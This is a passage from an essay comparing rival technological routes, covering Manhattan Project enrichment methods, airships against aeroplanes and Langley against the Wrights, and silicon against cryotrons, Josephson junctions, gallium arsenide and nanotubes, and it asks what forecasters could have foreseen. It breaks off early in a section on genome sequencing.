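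None of these rankings matched what happened. The reviewers had compared the separation methods as rivals, but no method was good enough alone, and they turned out to work best as stages of one process. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb's design, realised that feeding the electromagnetic plant even slightly enriched uranium would speed it up, and General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, ordered a thermal diffusion plant to supply it. By 1945 thermal diffusion was raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to just under 0.9%, gaseous diffusion was raising it further, and the electromagnetic plant, which had nearly lost its place, was taking it above 80% for the Hiroshima bomb.

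Plutonium produced the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945 in New Mexico, but the first bomb used in war, on 6 August, was made of uranium. A plutonium bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later. The plutonium route nearly failed for a reason that nobody had listed in 1942. In 1944 physicists found that plutonium from a reactor would start its chain reaction too early in the simple gun-like bomb they had planned, so they had to develop a much harder design that crushed the metal with explosives. Uranium-235 still worked in the simple design. If the project had relied on plutonium alone, it would have had no fallback.

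The five routes were a less complete hedge than their number suggests. The centrifuge and both diffusion methods needed uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound, as a gas or a liquid, so a failure to make it in quantity would have stopped all three. The pile did not need this compound or any separation of the two kinds of uranium.

The centrifuge later became the world's main method of enriching uranium. After the war, Soviet engineers and captured German and Austrian scientists, among them Gernot Zippe, developed a lighter machine whose rotor spun on a needle-like bearing in a vacuum. It used a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needed. The Soviet Union built centrifuge plants in the 1960s, European companies followed in the 1970s, and the last American gaseous diffusion plant closed in 2013. The 1942 verdict against the centrifuge was reasonable for a bomb needed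 within about three years, but it was a poor long-term forecast. Branwen's *Timing Technology* advises sponsors to keep returning to ideas that failed, because forecasts are often right about what will work and wrong about when.

### What hedging costs

Running several routes uses money that could speed up the best one. Whether to spread the money depends on how quickly the benefit of adding more to one route shrinks. Suppose that quadrupling a route's budget only doubles its success rate, and that $1 million buys a rate of 0.05 a year. A sponsor who puts $4 million into one route gets a rate of 0.10 a year, or an average wait of ten years. Spreading the money over four equally good routes gives a total rate of 0.20 and an average wait of five years.

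The best way to divide the money changes when one route is a clear favourite. If one route is three times as promising as each of the others, putting everything into it and dividing the money equally both give a total rate of 0.30. Putting three quarters into the favourite and dividing the rest among the others is best, and gives about 0.35. A forecaster who can identify a favourite therefore helps the sponsor decide how much to spend on each route, even if the forecast is too uncertain to justify dropping the others.

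This calculation depends on small sums buying at least some progress, as they do in laboratory research but not in large factories. Until 1942 the Manhattan Project was mostly paying for experiments, so Nelson's advice to keep pursuing several designs was cheap to follow. Bush's December report itemised $500 million of spending, and the final bill was more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive. The gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic plants alone took about half of it. The project paid for both because its leaders feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A sponsor who had enough money for only one such plant and split it among four would have finished none of them.

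## Flight: the better engine or the better understanding

The routes to flight had no common sponsor to compare them, as the Manhattan Project's did, and their supporters often had different goals. There were four main routes. An *airship* is a balloon with an engine and a rudder, which floats because its gas is lighter than air. An *ornithopter* flaps its wings like a bird. The other two routes both aimed at an aeroplane, which has fixed wings, but differed in what to build first. Hiram Maxim, who had invented a machine gun, and Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, began with a powerful engine. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, began with gliders to learn how to balance in the air.

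Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, followed Lilienthal. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they attributed this partly to their impatience with inventors who mounted costly machinery "on wings which no one knew how to manage".

### Different goals, different winners

| Goal | First airship | First aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Steered flight under power, with a person aboard | 1852 | 1903 |
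| Powered flight back to the starting point | 1884 | 1904 |
| Carrying passengers as a business | 1910 | 1914 |
| Crossing the Atlantic | July 1919 | May 1919 |
| Carrying paying passengers across the Atlantic | 1928 | 1939 |

Henri Giffard's airship of 1852 had a steam engine of about three horsepower, which let him steer but not fly back against the wind. *La France*, a French army airship with an electric motor, managed a round trip of about five miles in 1884. The German airship company DELAG carried passengers from 1910, mostly on excursions. If the goal is a scheduled service, the aeroplane won when a Florida company began flights across Tampa Bay in 1914.

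The race to cross the Atlantic also had several winners. An American flying boat, the NC-4, crossed in May 1919 with a stop in the Azores. In June, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. The British airship R34 crossed in July against the prevailing wind and then flew home, making the first round trip.

Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to engineers in Chicago, explained why airships had such a long lead. The power that a ship or an airship needs rises with the cube of its speed, so a ship that makes 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still make four with one horsepower. A flying machine that needs 1,000 horsepower to fly at 50 miles an hour cannot stay up at all with less than 500. Airship builders could therefore start with a weak engine and improve it, while aeroplane builders had to meet nearly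 the whole power requirement before they could fly under power. Wilbur expected the advantage to reverse at higher speeds. Doubling an airship's speed would take eight times the engine power, but he thought that doubling an aeroplane's would take less than twice the power, except at extremely high speeds.

### Langley's programme and the Wrights'

Both programmes tried to fly one person in a powered machine in late 1903. Langley had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896, which attracted the War Department's support. The department advanced $25,000 and promised another $25,000 on proof of progress, according to Financial History (2017). The Wrights paid for everything themselves. Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, found no detailed accounts, only a statement that their bicycle business averaged at most about $3,000 a year, which also had to cover their living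 expenses. Popular figures for their spending range from $1,000, given by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, to $2,000 in Our American Stories' *How the Wright Brothers Beat the World to the Sky*.

| | Langley | The Wrights |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 from the War Department | $1,000 to $2,000 of their own |
| Engine power | about 52 horsepower | about 12 horsepower |
| Engine weight per horsepower | 2.4 pounds | 12 to 15 pounds |
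| Weight of the machine with its pilot | about 750 pounds | about 750 pounds |
| Piloted glides beforehand | none | nearly 1,000 in autumn 1902 alone |
| Attempts at powered flight in 1903 | 2 | 5 |
| Longest flight | none | 59 seconds |

According to Google Arts & Culture, Langley's engine could run for ten hours, and no engine in the world had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906. But it took years to develop. Stephen Balzer, the first builder, could not get it to work properly, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* describes month after month of delay before Langley's assistant Charles Manly redesigned it. The Wrights wanted only eight horsepower from an engine weighing no more than 200 pounds. When no manufacturer offered a suitable one, they designed their own and had it running on a test block in six weeks.

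Manly piloted both of Langley's launches, from a houseboat on the Potomac on 7 October and 8 December 1903, and fell into the river both times. Monash University attributes the failures to paying too much attention to propulsion and too little to the stresses on the frame, while Langley blamed the launching gear. Two launches were too few to show whether the frame or the launcher was at fault, and neither gave Manly any practice in flying.

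Some of Langley's supporters later argued that his machine could have flown. In 1914 Glenn Curtiss, who was fighting the Wrights over patents, got it off the water for a few seconds at a time, and the Smithsonian honoured Langley because of those tests. But Curtiss had altered the machine, and according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, the Smithsonian itself published an article in 1942 showing that the reconstruction had been rigged.

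### Lift, propellers and control

The Wrights' advantage was in what they knew, and they acquired much of it because their glider of 1901 flew so badly. The standard formula for lift, in pounds, was

lift = *k* × wing area × (wind speed)² × *c*

where *k* is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat surface facing it, and *c* is the fraction of that pressure that a given wing shape produces at a given angle. The accepted value of *k* was 0.005. Lilienthal's tables gave 0.545 for *c* at an angle of three degrees. For a wing of 308 square feet in a wind of 17 miles an hour, the formula gives 243 pounds, just enough for the 240 pounds of the glider and its pilot. In practice, that wind would not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds.

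In the 1901 lecture, Wilbur suggested four causes: the wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, *k* was at least 20% too high, *c* was nearly 50% too high, and the two stacked wings slightly reduced each other's lift. The first three corrections alone bring 243 pounds down to about 102, so the four causes explain the failure well.

That autumn the brothers built a small wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from zero to 45 degrees, in steps of 2½ degrees. The results largely confirmed Lilienthal's table, though retellings often say they proved him wrong. Most of the error was in *k*, whose correct value is about 0.0033. The tests also showed that long, narrow wings lift better, and the brothers changed the wings from 22 feet by 7 to 32 feet by 5 for the 1902 glider.

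The Wrights also used the tables to design propellers, which they treated as wings moving in a spiral. Their first pair turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim's or Langley's, so a 12-horsepower engine gave them about eight useful horsepower. With propellers no better than Langley's, they would have needed a 16-horsepower engine to do the same, so better theory could make up for a weaker engine, up to a point.

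Control was the harder problem. Lilienthal, who balanced his gliders by shifting his body, died in a crash in 1896. The Wrights saw that this method could not scale up, because a gust pushes harder on a larger wing while the pilot's weight stays the same. They used the wind instead. The pilot twisted the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and gained lift, and a movable surface in front tilted the nose up or down. The control forces then grew along with the forces that upset the machine.

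Twisting the wings caused an unexpected problem. The side at the steeper angle also met more resistance and slowed down, sometimes so much that it sank instead of rising. A fixed tail fin made this worse. The brothers solved it with a movable rear rudder that worked together with the twisting. But their 1904 machines still sometimes rolled over in a turn, and they did not fully solve that until September 1905.

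Because gliders were cheap, the Wrights could get the practice they needed to find such faults. They calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years, or about nine seconds a glide. They themselves spent two minutes in the air in their first season, in 1900. By the end of 1902 they had a glider that they could control in winds of 36 miles an hour, and the powered machine would have much the same design, with an engine added.

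### How far the engine trend would have helped

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, makes the best case that engines mattered most. He argues that brains and insight decided who flew first, but the power-to-weight ratio of engines decided which decade it happened in. In figures his assistant Amogh Nanjajjar collected for engines from before and after 1903, this ratio improves steadily, and the first flight comes at about the time engines matched the muscles of birds. Kokotajlo adds that flight gets easier as engines get lighter for their power. With an engine a hundred times more powerful for its weight, a crude machine with a few rotors would fly, even without the Wrights' knowledge.

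Kokotajlo guessed the pattern before looking up any data, which counts in the pattern's favour, though he already knew when the first flight took place. The figure for birds comes from one species. He thinks that doubling or halving it would change little, and the pace of progress suggests he is right. The lightest gas engines went from 88 pounds per horsepower in 1890 to between 12½ and 15 in 1901, an improvement rate of about 0.17 per year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two moves the date by only about four years. He calls the case weak evidence and uses it only as an analogy for artificial intelligence.

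The larger problem is that "as good as a bird" can be measured in more than one way. The *Conclusion* of the engineer Octave Chanute's survey *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) puts bird muscle at 20 pounds per horsepower in ordinary flight and five or six pounds during the brief effort of take-off. Maxim had already built a steam engine of eight pounds per horsepower, so engines beat the ordinary-flight figure about ten years before the Wrights flew. Langley's engine easily beat the take-off figure, but the Wrights' never did. A forecaster using this trend would still have got the date right to within a decade or so, much better than most people managed.

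A forecast based on engines would not have picked the right team. In the mid-1890s Maxim's 8,000-pound machine could lift itself off the ground, but nobody could balance or steer it. In 1903 Langley's engine was about five times lighter for its power than the Wrights', but he failed too. These failures are consistent with Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that engines determined the decade in which flight arrived. But a route forecast has to identify which approach will succeed first, and by 1901 engines were no longer the bottleneck. Wilbur told the Chicago engineers that a suitable engine was "entirely practicable" and that only balancing and steering were still missing.

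The trend does help to choose between fixed wings, flapping wings and lifting screws (what people now call helicopters), once a forecaster knows what each of them needs. Chanute worked this out from experiments with models:

| Machine | Weight one horsepower could hold up | Share of the weight left for the engine | Heaviest engine that would do, per horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting screws | 45 pounds | one third | 15 pounds |
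| Flapping wings | 100 pounds | one quarter | 25 pounds |
| Fixed wings | 100 pounds | one half | 50 pounds |

As engines got lighter, they would become good enough for fixed wings first and for lifting screws last. Chanute's figures were too optimistic, since the Wrights' machine carried only about 63 pounds per horsepower and its engine made up about a fifth of the weight. But he was right about the order, and right that engines of 10 or 15 pounds per horsepower might be enough if inventors solved the other problems.

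### What people forecast

Chanute's survey is probably the best route forecast in the history of flight. He ranked fixed wings first among the heavier-than-air machines and named balance as the most important and difficult remaining problem, nine years before anyone solved it. He gave no date, and he hoped for a machine that would balance itself, whereas the Wrights deliberately built one that depended on its pilot. He also still considered the airship a possible route. In a survey in Popular Science Monthly (1904), three months after the Wrights' flight, he described "dawnings of two possible solutions".

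Chanute's table also contradicts a common story, repeated in a talk abstract published by Auburn University, that people trying to fly imitated birds until the Wrights asked different questions. Maxim and Langley had both chosen fixed wings and propellers years before. The Wrights learned from birds too, though more about balance than flapping.

The best-known sceptic is Simon Newcomb, an eminent astronomer who argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901) that carrying even one person would take "some new metal or some new force". Doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so small machines have the advantage, and Newcomb expected the first successful one to carry nothing heavier than an insect. The scaling law is correct, and Chanute had used it to advise building for one person. But the size at which a machine fails depends on measured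 weights and engine powers, so it cannot be worked out from the law alone. Langley's models and Maxim's machine had already lifted far more than an insect.

In October 1903 Newcomb raised another objection, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), asking how a flyer that stays up only by moving fast could ever slow down and land. The Wrights had been landing gliders at more than 20 miles an hour since 1900, without injury, and Wilbur had published the fact. In the longer quotation in Today in Science History, Newcomb denies that failure necessarily followed from past experience, a hedge that most retellings leave out. But he was slow to change his mind. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reported that he still doubted the practical possibilities in the autumn when Wilbur was flying before crowds in France. In 1911, two years after Newcomb's death, Scientific American's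 *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) pointed out that a long cross-country flight had needed no new force or material.

Newcomb was equally doubtful about airships. He calculated that one would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same load, and concluded that airships would not become an ordinary way of moving passengers or freight. DELAG was selling airship tickets nine years later, but in the long run he was right. The physicist Lord Kelvin, by contrast, wrote in 1896 that he had no faith in any kind of aerial navigation except ballooning. An article in The Fortnightly Review reported the opposite opinion, that the balloon had held back the study of flight by drawing attention away from wings.

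Even Wilbur Wright's own forecasts conflicted. He recalled in 1908 that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. In another version of the story, he said a thousand. Yet in September 1901, a few weeks after the disappointing glides that prompted the remark, he told the Chicago engineers that the age of flying machines would arrive as soon as someone solved the problem of balance. The remark shows how discouraged he was, but his reasoning is in the lecture, which correctly identified balance as the next problem to solve.

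Retellings also make the War Department's verdict on Langley look worse than it was. The department thought a machine of practical use would take years of work by experts and thousands of dollars. Writers often contrast this with the Wrights' flight nine days after Langley's last crash, but that flight covered 852 feet in a straight line. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* dates the first practical aeroplane, able to turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, to October 1905. The department's estimate of "years" was about right, although two bicycle makers did the work. The New York Times was badly wrong when it guessed, after Langley's first crash, that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years.

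### How the winner looked beforehand

In 1900 a forecaster who studied improvement rates would have seen engines quickly getting lighter and expected powered aeroplanes soon, probably Langley's. Gliders had no similar record of improvement. Lilienthal and the English engineer Percy Pilcher had both died flying them, and nobody had a numerical measure of progress in balancing. Airships had been flying under power for nearly fifty years. When the Wrights began making flights of several minutes in 1904, the Dayton newspapers took little interest, because airships had flown for longer.

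Modularity would have been a better guide if the forecaster had looked at how inventors worked. The parts of an aeroplane depend heavily on each other, but the Wrights tested them separately, with the wing shapes in a tunnel, the controls on a kite and then a glider, and the engine on a block. Because gliders were small and cheap, they could run hundreds of trials of the part that mattered most. Langley tested his full-sized machine whole, with a pilot on board, and each failure set him back months.

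The airship's early success fits the view that the route requiring the least new understanding reaches the goal first. Among aeroplanes, however, the Wrights succeeded first by a route that required new knowledge of lift, propellers and control. They won because the builders who put the engine first needed the same knowledge but had put off looking for it. Someone comparing the two plans in 1900 could have asked which unsolved problem each would face next, and Chanute had already published a list of those problems.

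A forecast based on financial backing would have favored the losers. Maxim spent $100,000 before giving up, the French government paid for Clément Ader's unsuccessful machine, and the War Department funded Langley. The Wrights had a shop, one mechanic and the money left over from their bicycle business.

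## Computing devices: silicon's merits or its backing

The best-funded inventors lost the race to fly, but in computing silicon won and has also had far more money behind it than any rival. We therefore can't tell from its success alone whether it was the better material or only the better supported one. Three races help separate these explanations, because silicon had very different amounts of support at the start of each. The goals were to replace the vacuum tube as the switch in computers, to build a whole circuit as one reliable unit, and to replace silicon in the processors of ordinary computers.

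### Replacing the vacuum tube

A computer needs switches in which one electrical signal turns another on or off. Until the 1950s these were vacuum tubes, which were bulky, ran hot and burned out. Inventors worked on at least six replacements. Three were transistors, made from semiconductors (materials such as germanium and silicon, whose ability to conduct can be controlled):

- In a *point-contact transistor*, two fine metal points press on a crystal, and a small current through one controls a larger current through the other.
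- In a *junction transistor*, a small current into the thin middle layer of a three-layer crystal controls a larger current between the outer layers.
- In a *field-effect transistor*, the voltage on a metal plate creates an electric field that makes the semiconductor beside it conduct or stop conducting.
- In a *cryotron*, a current through a coil creates a magnetic field that stops the wire inside the coil from being superconducting, meaning free of electrical resistance.
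- A *parametron* is a circuit that, when driven at twice its natural frequency, settles into one of two opposite rhythms, which stand for 0 and 1.
- In *magnetic logic*, reversing the magnetism of a small ring sends a pulse down a wire that can reverse the next ring.

The field-effect transistor was the oldest of the six ideas but the last of the three transistors to work. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on one in 1926 and Oskar Heil filed another in the 1930s, but according to the Computer History Museum's *1926*, no records show that either inventor built a working device. William Shockley of Bell Laboratories tried to build one before and after the Second World War and failed both times. In 1946 his colleague John Bardeen calculated that electrons trapped at the crystal's surface could explain the failures, because they cancel the field before it reaches the interior.

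Bardeen and Walter Brattain were studying this problem when they made the first point-contact transistor in December 1947. Shockley then designed the junction transistor, which works inside the crystal and so largely avoids the surface. It soon ended commercial interest in the point-contact type, according to IEEE-USA InSight. The field-effect transistor was delayed until about 1959, when Bell Laboratories researchers found that a layer of silicon dioxide, grown by heating silicon, neutralised most of the surface traps. Even then, according to EEJournal, "almost no one wanted" it. Nearly all computer chips are now built from field-effect transistors.

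The junction transistor replaced the vacuum tube, but it was not the only candidate. By about 1960, companies were also selling computers based on parametrons and magnetic amplifiers. Those were slower, and transistors kept getting faster and cheaper.

The cryotron had strong backing. Mody (2016), in *Between research and development*, reports that IBM had a 100-person cryotron programme with money from the US National Security Agency, and that by 1961 General Electric had made a working integrated memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits of the time. General Electric gave up about a year later, and IBM stopped in early 1965. One General Electric engineer recalled foreseeing "the end of cryotrons" because silicon circuits worked at room temperature and in large arrays.

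Silicon also started behind another semiconductor, germanium, which was used in the first transistors and in most of those sold in the 1950s. But germanium's oxide dissolves in water, so it could not protect the surface as silicon's does. Computers would probably run on germanium if early use had been enough for lock-in.

### Three military programmes and an outsider

Transistors were more reliable than tubes, but designers used so many parts that whole systems still failed. According to the Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official history from the mid-1960s, the B-58 bomber had twelve times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17. If each part has a 99.99% chance of surviving a flight, the chance that no part fails is about 90% for a system of 1,000 parts and 30% for a system of 12,000.

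The armed services backed different solutions:

| Sponsor | Route | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Tinkertoy | Machines put parts on small ceramic wafers, then joined four to six wafers with wires and put a tube on top |
| Navy | Thin film | Factories deposited resistors and capacitors as films on an inactive base and attached transistors separately |
| Army | Micro-Module | A stack like Tinkertoy's, with transistors instead of tubes |
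| Air Force | Molecular electronics | A single piece of specially made material would do the job of a whole circuit |

The Navy's and Army's routes needed little new knowledge. Time's *Automatic Factory* reported that six Tinkertoy blocks, made on automatic machines, held all the circuits for a six-tube radio. But the blocks still contained separate parts and connections that could fail.

The Air Force wanted devices at least ten times as reliable as existing components and thought only a solid block could provide this. A quartz crystal is a rough example, because its vibration does the work of several components. But nobody knew how to design materials for most circuit functions. A Defense Department advisory group and much of the scientific community criticised the plan for starting from "abstract" requirements rather than scientific fact. The Air Force gave Westinghouse a contract anyway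 in April 1959.

By then the winning technology, the integrated circuit, already existed. Jack Kilby joined Texas Instruments in 1958 and was meant to work on its micro-module programme, but he found the Army's system needlessly complicated, according to ChipsEtc's *The RCA Micro-Module*. The Computer History Museum's *1958* recounts how he realised that one piece of semiconductor could contain every kind of component, and demonstrated a germanium circuit on 12 September. The museum lists earlier devices that put several components on one chip (counters from Bell Laboratories and IBM, and shift registers and logic gates from RCA), but none of them offered a general way to build circuits.

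Kilby's circuit could not be mass-produced because fine gold wires arched above the chip to connect its components. Texas Instruments sold only a few dozen units of its first product, at $450 each. IEEE Spectrum's *July 1958* notes that Kilby knew about the problem and suggested laying gold on silicon's oxide instead. In early 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out a practical version, with all the wiring printed as metal lines on top of the oxide.

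Texas Instruments had working integrated circuits before the Air Force offered it money, and Fairchild developed its own without government support. The Air Force history's own chronology therefore does not support its claim that the integrated circuit was the first practical result of molecular electronics. The Air Force deserves more credit for later paying Texas Instruments to develop production methods and for buying the circuits in quantity. One early result was a demonstration computer that weighed 10 ounces and was 150 times smaller than a conventional equivalent, according to Texas Instruments' *A Microminiature Computer*.

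In 1962 the Air Force needed a longer range for its Minuteman missile, which meant either buying expensive new rocket motors or making the electronics lighter. Autonetics, the company responsible for the guidance system, compared thin films, Micro-Modules and integrated circuits, and chose integrated circuits. The choice is unusually good evidence of their merits, because all three routes were considered for the same job and two of them had years of military support. According to History of Computer Communications, purchases for Minuteman and the Apollo spacecraft then drove the market through 1964, when integrated circuits were still too expensive for most buyers.

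Engineers reasonably objected to putting everything on one chip because a single bad component ruins the whole circuit. If each component has a 99% chance of working, a 20-component circuit works 82% of the time and a 100-component circuit only 37%. Manufacturers dealt with this by making many circuits on each slice of silicon, testing them before packaging and throwing away the failures. They could also reduce defects with practice.

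Forecasts at the time correctly predicted the benefits but were partly wrong about the route. Popular Electronics' *Molecular Electronics* (1960) predicted that the new equipment would be far smaller, lighter and more reliable than anything available, and eventually cheaper. Those predictions came true for circuits made of distinct transistors and resistors, but not for materials designed to work without them. In *Turning Potential into Realities* (2000), Kilby said the results had gone far beyond what anyone, including himself, had imagined in 1958.

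### IBM's superconducting computer

By the 1970s silicon was the established route, and researchers working on its rivals were trying to make a better processor for ordinary computers. IBM's candidate was the *Josephson junction*, two superconductors separated by an insulator so thin that pairs of electrons can pass through it without resistance. A small current or magnetic field switches the junction into a state with resistance, and the two states represent 0 and 1.

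*Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986) reports switching times as short as 4.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), faster than any semiconductor device of the time, at about a thousandth of the power. Low power mattered because it let engineers pack devices closer together without overheating, which shortened the wires. Wiring delays took up more than 40% of a conventional computer's cycle time. But a Josephson computer had to be kept in liquid helium at about −269 °C.

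Mody describes how the programme grew from one researcher's experiments in the mid-1960s to about 125 people and $20 million a year in the early 1980s. The NSA, which wanted faster machines to break Soviet codes, paid about a quarter. In 1975 Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist who later became a noted sceptic of such devices, called Josephson circuits the "most likely candidate" for much faster computers.

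In 1980 IBM asked a committee led by Emerson Pugh to compare Josephson and silicon chips over the next 15 years. The committee estimated that Josephson chips could someday be three to six times as fast as silicon chips that used the same power. But silicon had improved more than expected, and Josephson junctions sometimes failed to reset between steps. A task force then voted 12 to 3 to cancel the Josephson programme. Joseph Logue, one of the three dissenters, argued that bad management had made it impossible to judge the technology, and IBM gave him two years to run the programme.

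Pugh's second study found that fixing the resetting fault would make the circuits slower, that the memory cells were hard to shrink, and that even optimistic estimates compared less favourably with silicon than before. IBM cancelled the programme on 23 September 1983.

Silicon's pace was a large part of the problem. If silicon improves at *k* = 0.2, it will be 7.4 times as fast in ten years. A new device that needs ten years of development and is five times as fast as today's silicon will therefore be slower than silicon when it arrives. IBM's backers faced this kind of problem with the Josephson computer. A 1982 *National Geographic* article quoted by Mody said a Josephson machine might run 60 million instructions a second, ten times as many as the high-performance computers of the day. Silicon processors for desktop computers passed that speed about ten years later, without helium cooling.

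A Japanese programme that ran from 1981 to 1989 gives some idea of what IBM would have found if it had continued. It favoured niobium over IBM's lead alloys, which could change in storage at room temperature. Tech Monitor reported that Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory had built a complete four-chip Josephson computer that ran a billion instructions a second on a fraction of the usual power. Japan's researchers still concluded, as IBM had, that silicon was improving too fast for them to catch up. Because they reached this conclusion despite their success with niobium, it is less likely that IBM's management or its choice of metal was the main problem.

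US intelligence agencies continued to look for ways to use superconducting logic. The NSA later assessed a newer kind as a viable alternative to silicon, and R&D World reported research contracts for teams led by IBM, Raytheon-BBN and Northrop Grumman. As of December 2026, no company sells a conventional computer with superconducting logic. Josephson junctions are, however, used in sensitive magnetic sensors and some quantum computers.

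### Gallium arsenide and carbon nanotubes

A weak electric field moves electrons about six times as fast in gallium arsenide as in silicon, which promised faster switches at ordinary temperatures. IBM included the material in Pugh's second study, and silicon won there too. Gallium arsenide has no natural oxide as good as silicon's, its crystals are brittle, and the positive charges needed for low-power circuits move slowly in it. Its advantage also shrinks in very small transistors, where fields are strong and electrons in both materials approach similar top speeds. Seymour Cray, the best-known supercomputer designer, built the Cray-3 with gallium arsenide chips, but his company went bankrupt in 1995 without a commercial sale. The material instead became standard in lasers and in the radio amplifiers of mobile phones.

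The next candidate was the carbon nanotube, a sheet of carbon one atom thick rolled into a tube about a billionth of a metre wide. Avouris (2009), in *Carbon nanotube electronics and photonics*, called nanotubes ideally suited to replace silicon in the next generation of field-effect transistors. Around 2008, the emerging-devices group of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared forecast, examined seven possible successors to silicon circuits and picked one for faster development. Its choice, "carbon-based nanoelectronics", covers nanotubes and flat sheets of carbon called graphene.

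ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2011) projected that carbon devices would be ready for manufacture within five to ten years. The next edition, ITRS (2013), gave the same range, so the expected date had moved back two years. Both periods have now passed, and no company sells a nanotube processor.

Manufacturing is the bottleneck for nanotube transistors. In slides from 2014, Kreupl shows them outperforming silicon, then asks how anyone could place billions of tubes of a single type. Some nanotubes conduct like metals and can't be switched off. If only one tube in a million were metallic, a chip with a billion single-tube transistors would still have about 1,000 faulty ones. In 2019 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working microprocessor from more than 14,000 nanotube transistors, while silicon processors on sale that year had several billion transistors.

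The same 2011 document contains a better forecast. Members of the group also scored each device from 1 to 3 on eight criteria, for a total between 8 and 24, where a total above 20 meant the device was significantly better than silicon. No logic device reached 20. The best five scored between 17.9 and 18.9, and the document first discussed nanowire transistors, whose control electrode surrounds a very thin wire. It also predicted that silicon circuits would remain the main technology for the coming decade.

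Both judgements have held up. The most advanced chips of 2025 and 2026 are silicon, and their transistors have control electrodes that surround thin silicon sheets, which are similar to nanowires. A forecaster would have done better with the group's scores than with its pick. But the group chose its pick for the potential to change computing fundamentally, while in its scores it also gave credit for improvements to existing chips.

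### How much backing explains

The difference in spending is one good reason to think that backing protected silicon. *Superconducting computing* argues that IBM paid for Josephson development almost alone, while a whole industry paid to improve silicon. Worldwide semiconductor sales were well over $10 billion a year in the early 1980s. If manufacturers spent even a twentieth of that on research, silicon had at least 25 times the Josephson budget.

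Another reason is that the industry built silicon's established position into its judgements. Two of the eight ITRS criteria measured how well a device fitted existing silicon factories and designs. A device with full marks on the other six and the lowest mark on these two would score 20, which counted only as "slightly better" than silicon. The ITRS group also thought that a special-purpose circuit in a new technology would need to be about ten times better than its silicon equivalent to be worth adding to a chip. These rules make sense for companies that already own silicon factories, but they mean that a moderately better technology would lose to silicon.

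Physical reasons explain more of silicon's large lead. Its oxide protects the surface, insulates the control electrode of a field-effect transistor and supports the wiring between components. Rivals had to find other ways to do each of these things. In a Josephson junction, for example, the insulating layer has to be thin enough for electrons to pass through but free of gaps that would cause a short circuit. Such a layer is difficult to grow on suitable superconductors.

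Silicon also improved in a way that engineers could plan. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out the rules for shrinking a field-effect transistor. If every length and voltage falls to 0.7 of its previous value, the transistor takes up half the area, switches about 1.4 times as fast and uses half the power. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same space without producing more heat. This scaling worked until the mid-2000s, when engineers could not lower voltages much further. Because factories print all the parts of a layer at once, doubling the number of transistors did not double the manufacturing work.

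The timing also counts against backing as the main explanation. Germanium led silicon in the early 1950s, the three armed services favoured routes to small circuits other than the integrated circuit, and in the 1960s the junction transistor was far better established than the field-effect type. Silicon, the integrated circuit and the field-effect transistor all started behind and later won. According to Mody, IBM moved its main products from junction to field-effect transistors only in the early 1990s.

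Backing may still have decided the later contests. By 1980 silicon's faster progress had attracted money, which produced more progress, and no rival received similar sums. We therefore cannot know how gallium arsenide or nanotubes would have done with equal support. But more money would not have removed the need to cool Josephson circuits, and it might not have solved the problem of placing nanotubes.

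### What a forecaster could have seen

| | Junction transistor, about 1950 | Integrated circuit, 1958 | Silicon against its rivals, 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement rate | Almost no record | No record | Long record of fast improvement |
| Modularity | High, since one transistor could replace one tube | Parts not separable, but many small units made at once | As for the integrated circuit |
| New understanding needed | Little after 1947, except in making pure crystals | Little, but nobody had a practical way to wire the parts | Less than its rivals |
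| Backing | Strong, from Bell Laboratories | Much weaker than for the military routes | Far stronger than for any rival |

Improvement rates pointed to the winner only in the contest against silicon. They would not have helped in 1958, when the best clue was that the integrated circuit removed the connections that kept failing and used methods that transistor makers already had. The Micro-Module needed even less new knowledge, but it kept most of those connections. Molecular electronics would also have removed them, but it depended on materials that nobody knew how to design.

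A forecaster judging the routes by modularity in 1958 could have reached conflicting conclusions. The Micro-Module had the most separable parts, since a factory could test each wafer before stacking it, but it lost to the integrated circuit. Nobody could replace an integrated circuit's parts, but it won because a factory could make hundreds of copies together and keep the ones that worked.

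## Genome sequencing: a divided plan or heavier computing

Geneticists argued openly about modularity in 1997, when they had to choose between dividing the human genome among laboratories and having a computer assemble the whole genome. The genome is a chain of about three billion chemical units called *bases*, which come in four kinds, and sequencing means finding their order. There were three races: to a first draft of a human genome, a genome for $1,000, and a genome without gaps.

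### Joining short reads

Sequencing machines in the 1990s used a method that Fred Sanger developed in 1977. The method copies a fragment of DNA many times, stopping each copy at a random point with a dyed base, then sorts the copies by length and reads off the colours. The resulting sequence, called a *read*, covers 500 to 1,000 bases, according to The Scientist's *The Sequencing and Assembly of the Human Genome*, so the human genome takes millions of reads.

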